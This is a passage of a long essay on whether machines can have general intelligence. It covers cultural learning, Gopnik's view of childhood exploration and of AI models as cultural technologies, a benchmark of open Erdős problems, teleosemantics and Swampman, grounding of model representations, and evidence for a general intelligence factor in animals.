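where $\alpha$ is how much skill a typical copy loses, $\beta$ is how widely the copies vary, $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577 and $N$ is the number of people. If $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, skill grows in groups of more than about 616 people and declines in smaller ones. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost some complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Archaeologists have disputed this, and the evidence that larger populations have better tools is mixed.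 Still, the model shows that what a group can do need not be a measure of how clever its members are.

Tomasello and Henrich both think evolution gave people special equipment for learning from others. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that much of this equipment is itself learned. Her model case is reading, where years of lessons build a mechanism in the brain. She thinks imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking develop similarly. On her account, human babies start with modest advantages, including a friendlier temperament, more attention to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory.

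Some of the best evidence for Heyes's view comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who met in new schools in the late 1970s began to invent a sign language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested adults who had learned an early version, which had few signs for thinking and believing. These adults often failed to predict what a person with a mistaken belief would do. Two years later, after learning more of these signs, they did better. Against this, some experiments seem to show that babies keep track of other people's mistaken beliefs well before anyone could have taught them to, but several laboratories have failed to replicate the results.

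If Tomasello is right, a machine needs some substitute for an evolved ability to share attention and goals. If Heyes is right, a good general learner with a few suitable biases could pick up ways of thinking as well as facts, given the right teaching. Herrmann's experiment cannot show which of them is right, because by the age of two and a half the children had spent thousands of hours with adults who talked to them and copied their expressions.

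### Gopnik on childhood and care

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, starts from what computer scientists call the explore-exploit trade-off. A learner with limited time has to divide it between trying new options and using those already known to work. Someone who always orders her favourite dish never finds out whether another is better, but if she always tries a new one, she eats many bad meals. Gopnik thinks evolution eased this conflict by giving most of the exploring to children and most of the exploiting to adults.

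In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik describes childhood as a protected period of "broad, high-temperature search". The phrase comes from a computer method for solving problems, in which a program begins by making large random changes to its current solution, including many that make it worse, and gradually restricts itself to small improvements. If it narrowed its search too soon, it could get stuck with a mediocre solution. Gopnik suggests that children's play and odd ideas serve the same purpose as the early random changes, and may be the key to human creativity.

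In an experiment she and her colleagues published in 2014, children of four and five and adult students had to learn which blocks made a machine light up. In one version, lighting it took two blocks together. The children were quicker than the students to apply this unusual rule to new blocks, while the students tended to keep assuming that each block worked by itself. The result fits the idea that experience narrows the range of possibilities people consider. It does not show that children learn better in general, because the adults' assumption is usually a good one outside the laboratory.

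Exploring like this would be dangerous if nobody looked after the child. Young chimpanzees find most of their own food soon after they are weaned at about five. In hunter-gatherer societies, people typically eat more than they produce until their late teens, and parents, grandparents and others make up the difference. In a November 2025 lecture published by UC Berkeley News (2026), Gopnik called a system that develops over time and receives care from humans or other intelligent agents "the secret of human intelligence". She said a system with our kind of intelligence would need this too.

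Gopnik suggests that present methods leave out something needed to build such a machine, not that building one is impossible. Engineers might answer that they already deal with the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Programs that learn from reward try some actions at random, and a simulator lets them fail without serious consequences. In a loose sense, a language model is also protected and provided for during training. But almost everything in that training pushes it towards a score that its makers chose in advance. The children Gopnik describes explore before anyone has decided what the exploration is for, and their carers change their surroundings as the children change. She leaves open whether a machine needs this for general intelligence or only for a humanlike kind.

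### Large models as cultural technologies

Gopnik's view of present systems is clearer. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) hold that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents. Their central comparison, quoted in Pixel Envy's blog post *‘Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies’*, is with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies.

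The comparison depends on what makes a technology cultural. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, explains that knowledge can pass from one mind to another only through some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A cultural technology, such as printing, changes how knowledge is passed on. Shalizi thinks that language models do this too, and that they are more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper in the same line of work, rejects the idea that large models are on their way to becoming self-motivated agents.

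Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy tried to show the limits of such a technology by asking people and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most often associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and most of the models chose it less often. The researchers took this as a sign that models are good at passing on what people usually say about tools but worse at discovering new uses for them. However, they tested models from 2023, and weakness on one set of puzzles is poor evidence about later models.

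A more basic difficulty is that something can pass on culture and also be intelligent, like a schoolteacher. To show that a model is like a library rather than a teacher, Farrell and colleagues would have to identify something that intelligent agents do with the knowledge they receive and models do not. The obvious candidate is producing new knowledge.

### What a machine could inherit from the written record

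The importance of culture also supports a more optimistic argument about machines:

1. Most of the range of an educated adult's abilities depends on skills and knowledge that earlier people built up.
2. Much of this is now available as text, pictures and computer code.
3. A model trained on this record can learn to use what is in it, as well as repeat it.
4. So a model could acquire much of the human range without evolving or growing up.

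The first premise has support from Herrmann and colleagues, who say that a child raised outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. Nobody could ethically test this, but it fits what Henrich and Heyes say. If Heyes is right, the record may even contain ways of thinking. For example, a textbook that works through a proof line by line shows the reader how to reason as well as what is true.

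The second premise is only partly true, because people pass on a lot without writing it down. A cook can show a child how dough should feel, but a written recipe can only hint at it. This limits the range of abilities a model could learn from text, though text leaves out less of mathematics or law than of cooking.

Farrell and colleagues have most reason to reject the premise about learning. A printed encyclopedia contains a great deal of culture but cannot use it. Apes raised in human homes also show that exposure is not enough, since they do not develop anything like human abilities, although *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reports disagreement about how far such an upbringing changes them. The learner has to be able to absorb the culture around it. Language models evidently can absorb a lot, though only from far more words than any child hears. But GPT-5's inability to store new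 long-term memories is a real gap, because a child who learns something can build on it the next day and later teach it to someone else.

### A test on unsolved mathematical problems

Mathematics is a good place to look for new knowledge, because a proof can be checked even if the problem has gone unsolved for decades. It is also easy to mistake passing on known results for producing new ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Finding them was useful, and it is what one would expect from a cultural technology.

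A much better test was available by September 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as the most difficult and interesting of those still open in August. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The AI has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use a library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

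A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. One of the solved problems was about colouring networks of points joined by lines so that joined points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however close the finite parts of an infinite network all come to needing only two colours, the whole network could still need infinitely many. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if the finite parts come close enough to needing only two.

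With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The additional ones included a question Erdős first asked in 1931, about sets like {3, 5, 6, 7}, in which every choice of numbers has a different total. Erdős thought the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction had got the fraction down to about 22%, and Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes. Astra solved none of the others, although Adamczewski and Bloom report 172 completed attempts at 56 of them.

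By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. This total includes solutions from anyone, with any amount of computing or human help, so it is not comparable with the score of 2 under a fixed budget.

Even the two solutions are hard to reconcile with a strict contrast between transmitting knowledge and producing it. No one had published an answer for Astra to retrieve, and the experts' guess on the network problem was wrong. Farrell and colleagues could reply that the model recombined methods people had invented. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts need time to judge how much is new. But human mathematicians also work from existing methods, and a new combination can matter a great deal. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI proof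 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

Astra may still not explore as children do. It apparently considers more than one approach, since a first look at its six successful attempts on the network problem found three distinct arguments. But it began each attempt with an exact question and a program to check whether it had succeeded. This is close to what Gopnik means by exploiting, even if the search is inventive. Children often have neither when they start to play, so games without instructions are a closer match for what they do.

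Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that their problems measure the ability to answer questions, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas, the smaller results a proof depends on, is often much harder than proving them. Erdős supplied the questions in this test, and Bloom decided which ones were worth asking.

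## Whether the history of intelligence limits what can have it

Much of the argument about evolution and machines depends on whether intelligence requires a particular history. Salt is salt whether it comes from a mine or a laboratory, but a banknote has to come from the right bank, so even a perfect copy is a forgery. People who say that a machine needs a body, a childhood or a life to lose are usually describing how human minds came about. They may be right about human minds and still be wrong about machines.

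### Three inferences from evolved minds

Some arguments infer how intelligence must arise from how it did arise. Brooks, for example, thought engineers should begin with sensing and movement, partly because these had taken so long to evolve. Such arguments need the premise that no other route leads to the same result. Evolution could hardly have followed a different order, because every animal along the way had to feed itself and breed, so reasoning could develop only in creatures that already coped with their surroundings. A machine does not have to feed itself or reproduce while engineers are still building it. The order in which abilities evolved may therefore reflect the limits of evolution rather than anything about intelligence.

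People also often argue that any mind needs a feature because evolved minds have it. For example, nearly every animal that researchers have studied closely sleeps, and people who miss a night's sleep remember less of what they have just learned. Any system that learns may have to stop now and then to sort out what it has taken in, or perhaps only living cells need sleep and a machine could learn without it. To show that all minds need a feature, someone has to explain what it does for thinking and why nothing else could do the same job.

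Comparing animals can rule out a few possible requirements for intelligence. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* mentions that cuttlefish use neurons in their arms to solve complex problems, and that African grey parrots are about as clever as a human child despite having much smaller brains. This suggests that a large brain is not essential, at least for what parrots can do. But cuttlefish, parrots and people all have nerve cells and a common ancestor, so comparing them cannot show whether a mind needs nerve cells.

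The boldest inference is from one example of human-level intelligence to a general law. A single example can prove that something is possible, but not that its features are required. To get a law from the human case, we would have to assume that humans are typical of everything that could have general intelligence, and we have no second case to test that assumption. Studying more people doesn't help, since they all share the same ancestry. Optimists about machine general intelligence make the same inference when they argue that a bigger artificial network will become general because bigger brains came with general intelligence in humans.

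*Intelligence in animals, humans and machines* argues that current ideas of intelligence centre on humans, and that looking at engineered systems as well as living ones would give a more sober view. This seems sensible, but engineered systems can't provide an undisputed second example of intelligence, because people disagree about whether they are intelligent.

### What aeroplanes do and do not prove

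Moravec used flight to argue that engineers can match what nature does. Flight is also a good test of whether the history of an ability limits what can have it. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved powered flight separately, and all of them flapped their wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping. A careful naturalist in 1850 could have wrongly concluded from the four independent cases that powered flight requires flapping, and would have had better evidence than anyone has about what human-level intelligence requires.

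An albatross and an airliner both stay up because their wings push enough air downwards to support their weight. No list of flying animals could have shown that flight requires lift but not flapping. Engineers needed a theory of how wings work. We have no comparable theory of general intelligence, so we cannot yet say with the same confidence which features of human minds are necessary for it, as lift is for flight, and which are optional, like flapping.

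The comparison also depends on agreement about what flying is. Anyone can see whether a machine stays in the air and goes where its pilot steers it. If the definition of flying had also required landing on a twig, the Wright brothers would have failed. People do not agree on what intelligence is, so GPT-5 can do well by one definition and badly by another. Aeroplanes show that a machine can do something by means that evolution never used, but without an agreed account of what a mind does, they cannot show that a language model does it too.

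### Selection and what a thought is about

The best reason to think that history matters comes from the puzzle of how anything in the brain can be about something else, such as a dog. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) begins with the natural suggestion that a brain state is about dogs if dogs cause it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a horse in bad light may cause the same state. We want to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog, but if a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, and the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

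Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander think that states in the brain have biological functions in the same way that hearts do, and that these functions help to determine what the states are about. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping, unlike the noise, helped past animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts today. A heart has therefore failed if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps well without making a noise.

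Neander's main example is the toad. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured toads with these states because they caught more flies, so on Neander's account the states represent small, dark, moving things. If one of these states occurs when no such thing is there, the toad has made an error. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the ability to explain error as an advantage of teleosemantic theories over other scientific theories of meaning. He adds that teleosemantic theories are controversial because they make an animal's present thoughts depend on its past.

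They also leave some questions about content open. Millikan puts more weight on what the rest of the animal does with a state, and would say that the toad's state represents food. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Fodor's complaint that if all the small, dark, flying things around are flies, biology does not distinguish detecting flies from detecting small, dark, flying things. Selection history would then not determine which of the two the state represents.

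If a theory of this kind is right, a machine without a suitable past has no thoughts about anything, however well it talks. Millikan's and Neander's theories depend on a system's history, unlike the argument from self-maintenance, which requires a system to keep itself going now.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact molecular copy of him. The copy goes to his house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the theories just described, nothing in its head has a function yet, so its apparent thoughts aren't about anything.

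Many people find this absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses their intuition by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*: the copy has eyes and hands, and it laughs if you tickle it. Davidson disagreed. He thought the copy could not recognise his friends, since it had never met them.

Supporters of teleosemantics often reply that they want to explain what thoughts are in real animals, so an impossible coincidence is no more of a problem for them than an imaginary liquid that looks like water is for chemists. But real animals can raise a similar problem. Suppose a mutation gives one toad a new kind of detector that helps it catch prey other toads miss. The detector has no history of selection, so teleosemantics seems to imply that the toad's descendants could see the prey with it but the toad itself could not.

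Nicholas Shea, whose view Landau and Keren favour, takes a middle position. He agrees that Swampman has no settled thoughts in its first moments. But as it learns from its successes and failures, its brain states acquire functions and begin to represent things. Learning can then provide some of the functions that evolution provided for Davidson. This account handles the mutant toad fairly well, since catching prey a few times might be enough for its brain states to acquire functions.

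Both sides should accept that Swampman would do as well as Davidson in any examination, because their brains work in the same way. So even if Millikan is right that history determines what a creature's thoughts are about, it does not determine what the creature can do. Legg and Hutter define intelligence only by how well an agent achieves goals, so by their definition Swampman is intelligent as soon as he exists.

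In his worry about look-up tables, Maudlin treats a system's origin as evidence of what is going on inside it, so we would need it less if we could examine the inside directly. Millikan, by contrast, thinks a system's past matters even if we already know everything about its inside.

### Whether training counts as a history

Training changes a language model step by step according to how well it performs, and this history might give the model's internal states functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that it can. They start from an old comparison with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where definitions lead only to more symbols and never to things in the world. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position.

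They think the model can escape if its states carry information about the world and it has a history that gives it the function of getting the world right. They consider the first condition fairly easy to meet, because people who dealt with the world wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because of what others have said.

The requirement for a function is harder to meet because the first stage of training rewards a model only for predicting the next word. If a web page contains the false claim that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a model still succeeds by predicting "Moon". *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also expresses doubt that this stage gives a model functions that concern particular things in the world.

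Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on training with human feedback. Workers rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and engineers use its scores to adjust the first. When the adjusted model gives a false answer, it fails at something it learned to do, so the answer can count as a mistake about the world. More tentatively, they suggest that a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello may acquire the function of predicting legal moves on a board that its training data never showed.

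On their account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things in the world. Their example is SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps. The robot handles real apples, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded in fetching them. The robot's contact with apples therefore does nothing to make the model's words refer to them.

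*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes training as a form of artificial selection. The comparison is loose for the first stage, in which a program repeatedly corrects one network instead of choosing among rivals. Reward training is closer, since it favours the better of several attempts. But if Shea is right that learning can create functions, it matters little whether either stage counts as selection. A function requires that some pattern in the network be there because of what it did earlier, and both kinds of training seem to meet this requirement.

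The workers who rank the answers are a more serious problem. They reward answers they believe, so if most of them believe the story about the Great Wall, training will favour repeating it. This makes it unclear whether the model has the function of saying what is true or what people will approve of. The same problem arises in deciding whether the toad detects flies or small dark things.

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that teleosemantics gained its credibility by explaining animals without language. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry regardless of what anyone thinks of it, whereas a language model, in his view, depends on its human raters for its connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that most people likewise depend on others for their connection to uranium. Cojocariu would say that this is possible only because people have already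 encountered many other things directly. A child who learns the word "cat", for example, usually knows some cats already and can connect the word to them.

Human approval is also no longer the only way to correct a model. In a more recent blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models are now more often part of systems that use tools. If training rewards a model for writing programs that run correctly, the model fails when its program crashes, even if every rater would have approved of the program. Such a failure is closer to the frog's hunger than a rater's disapproval is. This reply works well for computer code but less well for a subject like cats.

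Cojocariu also holds that no test conducted in language can distinguish a real connection to the world from sufficiently good mastery of words. If so, a model without the connection could pass any written examination. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a similar question for Coelho Mollo and Millière, whether models could be just as successful without this connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the connection amounts to intelligence. They point out that some cells in the visual part of the brain represent edges without understanding anything about edges. Whether or not training gives a model's words a meaning of their own, we still have to find out how broad its abilities are.

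### Deery on survival needs

Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, applies evolutionary history to intelligence directly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The survival needs of an evolved species are what most fundamentally shape its intelligence, and they are also what ought to measure it.
2. Evolution does not shape artificial systems, so the people who build them have to provide a suitable equivalent.
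3. They could describe this equivalent explicitly or reproduce it, but it is unclear how to do either.
4. So we cannot at present build systems that are intelligent "in anything like the way" that evolved animals are.

Language models may have an equivalent of this evolutionary history, since they learn from text by people who had survival needs. But even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that machines are not intelligent in the way evolved animals are. The first aeroplanes flew, though not in the way a swallow does. Concluding that machines are not intelligent at all requires the further premise that there is no other way to be intelligent, which the people who build them deny.

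The claim about measurement would supply this missing premise if survival needs were the right measure of all intelligence, since a machine that needs nothing would then have no intelligence to measure. But Deery makes the claim only about evolved species, and it would be hard to extend. Legg and Hutter noted that bacteria might come first by the test of bare survival. Measuring each species against its own needs works better for the nutcracker and its caches, but it fits people badly, since we don't judge a mathematician by whether her theorems helped her find food. We also judge a pianist's hands by how well they play, even though climbing and making tools presumably shaped the human hand.

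### Bakshi's test for what is necessary

Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, accepts that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, a preprint from July 2026, he tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what people merely happen to have. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. A feature counts as necessary only if a system without it would fall short of this definition across "some non-trivial class of domains". He also requires support from at least two separate fields. He began with thirty candidates and, after merging those that overlapped, kept twenty-three, including embodiment, causal reasoning and cultural transmission.

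Causal reasoning passes the test well. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. Someone who had only records of barometer readings and storms could not work out what pushing the needle would do, because the same records would fit a world in which barometers cause storms. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has shown mathematically that such records are not enough without further assumptions about causes. This holds for a person, a crow or a computer, so the case that causal reasoning is necessary does not rest on the human example. Pearl's result does not require a system to acquire its assumptions about causes in any particular way, and a machine might get them from its own experiments or from reading about other people's.

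Embodiment and cultural transmission have no such proof behind them. Bakshi admits that the claim that a disembodied system cannot have general intelligence goes beyond the evidence. He also says it is harder to show that a system must take part in passing on culture than that it needs what culture has produced. Asking for support from two fields doesn't help much here, because anthropologists and lawyers may agree that human thinking depends on bodies, but they have all been studying humans.

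The test is also too loose. A person born without a sense of smell cannot blend perfumes by nose, so by this test smell would seem necessary for general intelligence, unless perfume is too trivial to count. Bakshi gives no rule for deciding which classes of domains are trivial. He concedes that his method is easier to state than to carry out, and that its reliance on humans may have made some human features look universal. He asks the right question, but any convincing answer he gives comes from a theory about the task.

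### Experiments and definitions

Part of this dispute can be tested. Anyone who thinks that a body is necessary can predict which tasks systems without bodies will keep failing, then check whether they still fail with more text and computing power. A better test would be to train two systems that differ only in that one controls a robot and the other learns from a record of what the robot sensed and did. Researchers could then give both systems problems that neither had met. If the second system did as well as the first, that would show that controlling the robot was not necessary for those problems. If it did worse, the result would be weaker evidence than a success, because a different substitute for control might still work.

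Researchers can also look inside a model to test whether its internal states represent anything. Landau and Keren warn against relying on correlations alone. They describe a study in which many apparent similarities between large models disappeared once researchers allowed for chance matches, which become more common as models grow. Changing a state and observing the effect is more informative. When researchers altered the Othello model's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. The model was evidently using the record, even though it had learned only from lists of moves.

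No experiment of either kind could settle whether Swampman thinks, because only its past distinguishes it from Davidson. Whether that past should count depends partly on what we want to use the word "intelligent" for. We refuse forged banknotes because money would soon be worthless if anyone could print it. Someone who needs a contract translated has no similar practical reason to turn Swampman away, but a court that had to decide whether Swampman meant what it said under oath might.

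## Whether animals and machines have a general factor of intelligence

Intelligence could be one ability or a collection of many. The best-known evidence that it is one ability is the general factor, or g, in human test scores. The psychologist Charles Spearman, who described g in 1904, thought that a single general ability produced it. Researchers have since looked for a general factor in mice, monkeys, dogs, birds and language models, and have often found one. These findings are harder to interpret, because a general factor can also appear where there is no general ability.

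### How to extract a general factor

Two tests correlate when those who do well on one tend to do well on the other. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means they show no such tendency. Suppose several hundred people take four tests, and every pair of tests has a fairly modest correlation of 0.3. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance, or spread, of 1, which makes the total variance 4.

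The usual method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted total of the four scores on which people differ most. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the spread just by choosing bigger weights. No test stands out here, so each gets a weight of ½, and the variance of the weighted total is

$$\lambda_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(4 \times 1 + 12 \times 0.3) = 1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$$

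The four ones are the variances of the tests. The twelve 0.3s are the correlations, with each of the six pairs counted twice. Statisticians call 1.9 the first eigenvalue. Since 1.9 is 47.5% of 4, they say that the first component "explains" 47.5% of the variance. This means that a single number for each person captures almost half of the differences in the four sets of scores, not that the component causes those differences.

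With $k$ tests and a correlation of $r$ between every pair, the first component's share of the variance is $(1 + (k-1)r)/k$. If the tests correlate at 0.3, four of them give about 48% and twelve give only 36%. Four unrelated tests would give 25%, but chance typically raises this to around 40% in a sample of 20 animals. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes g as a factor that explains more than 30% of the variance, but a short set of tests on a few animals could easily exceed 30% by chance. A better check is to generate random scores for the same number of animals and tests, and accept only components larger than those the random scores produce.

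Human test scores pass this check easily. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variance in scores at 40 to 50%.

### How many small abilities can look like one

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed with dice that tests can all correlate without a general ability. Imagine that the mind contains 1,000 small abilities, and that how good someone is at one has nothing to do with how good she is at another. Each test draws on 300 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of her strengths in those 300. Any two tests will share about 90 abilities, because the second test picks up 30% of the 300 that the first one uses. The correlation between them is the shared part divided by the whole:

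$$r \approx \frac{0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1000}{0.3 \times 1000} = \frac{90}{300} = 0.3$$

Four such tests have a first eigenvalue of about 1.9, as in the first example. The same correlations would arise if one general ability accounted for 30% of the variance in each test and a separate ability for each test accounted for the rest. So we can't tell from the correlations alone which kind of mind produced them.

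*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes another possibility, which the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. Mental processes may start out independent in a young child and then help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Correlations between abilities would then build up over the years, even without a general ability at the start.

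Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Psychometric g in humans is beyond serious doubt, and it predicts success at school and work. This does not prove that psychological g exists, because a sum can also predict things. National income, for example, predicts how many cars and hospitals a country has, although it is only the total of what millions of people earn.

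*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that a general factor also describes a group rather than any of its members. A group of identical geniuses would have no general factor, because there would be no differences between them to explain. A group can therefore have a strong general factor without being intelligent, or lack one even though its members have broad abilities.

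### Differences between individual animals

In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding the way through a pool, telling smells apart and learning which signal came before a shock. They chose tasks that made different demands on the senses and muscles, so that poor eyesight, say, would not lower a mouse's score on every task. Scores on every pair of tasks correlated positively, and one factor explained 38% of the variance. With five tasks, that corresponds to an average correlation of only a little over 0.2. In some other studies of mice, one factor explained 55 to 60% of the variance.

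*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists similar reports of a general factor in monkeys, dogs and some birds, but it is unclear whether they all have the same cause. Animals may do well on a range of tests because they are quick to associate a cue with food, while people may look for a rule.

The correlations in these studies are often weak. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reviews three earlier sets of animal tests with 15 correlations each. Of these 45 correlations, 26 were below 0.25, and such studies typically tested fewer than 20 animals. Even tasks meant to measure the same ability were only weakly related in the pheasants.

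A 2020 meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues examined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks. The correlations averaged about 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.09 to 0.29. Poirier and colleagues concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is fairly weak, and warned that researchers often extract a factor without checking whether their data suit the method.

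The average correlation of 0.18 probably underestimates how closely the abilities themselves are related. A mouse may do badly on a test because it is frightened or not hungry that day, and this kind of noise weakens every correlation. If half the variance in each test were noise, a true correlation of 0.36 would show up as 0.18. Correcting for the noise would bring animals closer to humans, whose tests are longer and more reliable. But other irrelevant influences can inflate correlations. A bold animal, for example, may explore more and so do better on every task without being any cleverer. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats the common factor it found in dogs as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it, and mentions that exploring could either improve general ability or just help a dog during testing.

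The evidence from chimpanzees is less favourable. *A Modular Mind?* describes an experiment in which Herrmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees on 15 kinds of physical and social problem. A single factor could not account for the differences between individuals. When Herrmann and Call looked in 2012 for chimpanzees that were good at everything, they again found clusters of abilities. This is a problem for the view that human g is a stronger form of something all mammals have, since chimpanzees are much more closely related to us than mice are.

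### Differences between species

Correlations between species can differ from correlations within one. Large mammal species generally live longer than small ones, but large dogs die younger than small dogs. Similarly, species that are good at one kind of problem could tend to be good at others even if individuals within each species showed no such tendency.

In 2011, Reader, Hager and Laland looked for a general factor of intelligence across 62 primate species. They searched about 4,000 papers for reports of new behaviour, tool use, learning from others and similar signs of intelligence, and corrected the counts for how much each species had been studied. They combined these counts with data on diet and group size. One component explained 47% of the variance and depended mainly on the measures of cognition. Species that scored higher on this component tended to have larger brains.

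This is good evidence against the view that primate abilities evolved completely independently, but a few species have a large influence on such counts. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that three groups (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys) supplied 96% of the recorded cases of tool use in an earlier collection of the same kind. Published reports are also an imperfect guide to what a species can do. For example, observers have rarely reported true imitation in marmosets and their relatives, but careful laboratory tests have found it.

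Laboratory scores avoid that problem. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* uses Reader's measure and a second one, which Deaner and colleagues built from primates' performance on tasks in captivity. Reader and colleagues had found that the two measures agree to some extent, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from what observers choose to write down.

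Smaller comparisons have given less consistent evidence for a general factor. *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* reports results from four tests of self-control and related abilities. Three contributed to a component that explained 38.5% of the variance. The fourth, in which a reward moves from its usual hiding place to a new one, was associated with a second component that explained 29.7%. *A Modular Mind?* reports that Schmitt and colleagues found differences between macaques and baboons only on particular kinds of task.

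The psychologist Euan Macphail drew a much more radical conclusion in the 1980s. He proposed that no vertebrate apart from humans, whom he excepted because of language, has been shown to be more intelligent than any other. Fish, pigeons and monkeys score differently on tests, but he thought that differences in eyesight, movement or motivation might explain this. For example, when the rewarded choice keeps switching, rats get faster at adjusting to each switch. Goldfish did not improve in some early experiments, but they did in later ones that used different training.

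Macphail's proposal is hard to refute, because a critic can never rule out every difference in how well a test suits each species. This makes it useful as a warning but less convincing as a description of animals. If chimpanzees keep doing better than goldfish on many tests that researchers have tried hard to make fair, greater intelligence eventually becomes the simpler explanation. But if Macphail were right, all vertebrates might share one general way of learning that comparing species would never reveal, because a factor can only appear where there are differences.

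### Burkart and colleagues and their critics

Burkart and colleagues reviewed much of this evidence in 2017 and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They also said that a common factor in test scores is not enough to show general intelligence, because behaviour that looks clever may be a fixed routine. A digging wasp interrupted while measuring a hole, for example, starts the whole procedure again. They wanted researchers to check whether animals with high scores also reason well and behave flexibly. They thought that rodents increasingly pass such tests, but that few people had tried them on primates or birds.

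They find general intelligence puzzling because, like Tooby and Cosmides, they would expect selection to favour specialised abilities. They argue that general learning is advantageous when young animals can learn from others what is worth knowing. They add that a skill learned this way can become fast and automatic with practice, as driving does. An adult's separate skills may therefore have come from a general ability to learn, and low correlations between adults' scores may partly reflect what each adult has practised.

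The review drew 28 commentaries. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", so it cannot tell us how minds work or how they evolved. Thomson's example supports their main point, since very different minds can produce the same pattern of scores. The pattern is still informative, because it rules out minds whose abilities are both independent of one another and used one at a time.

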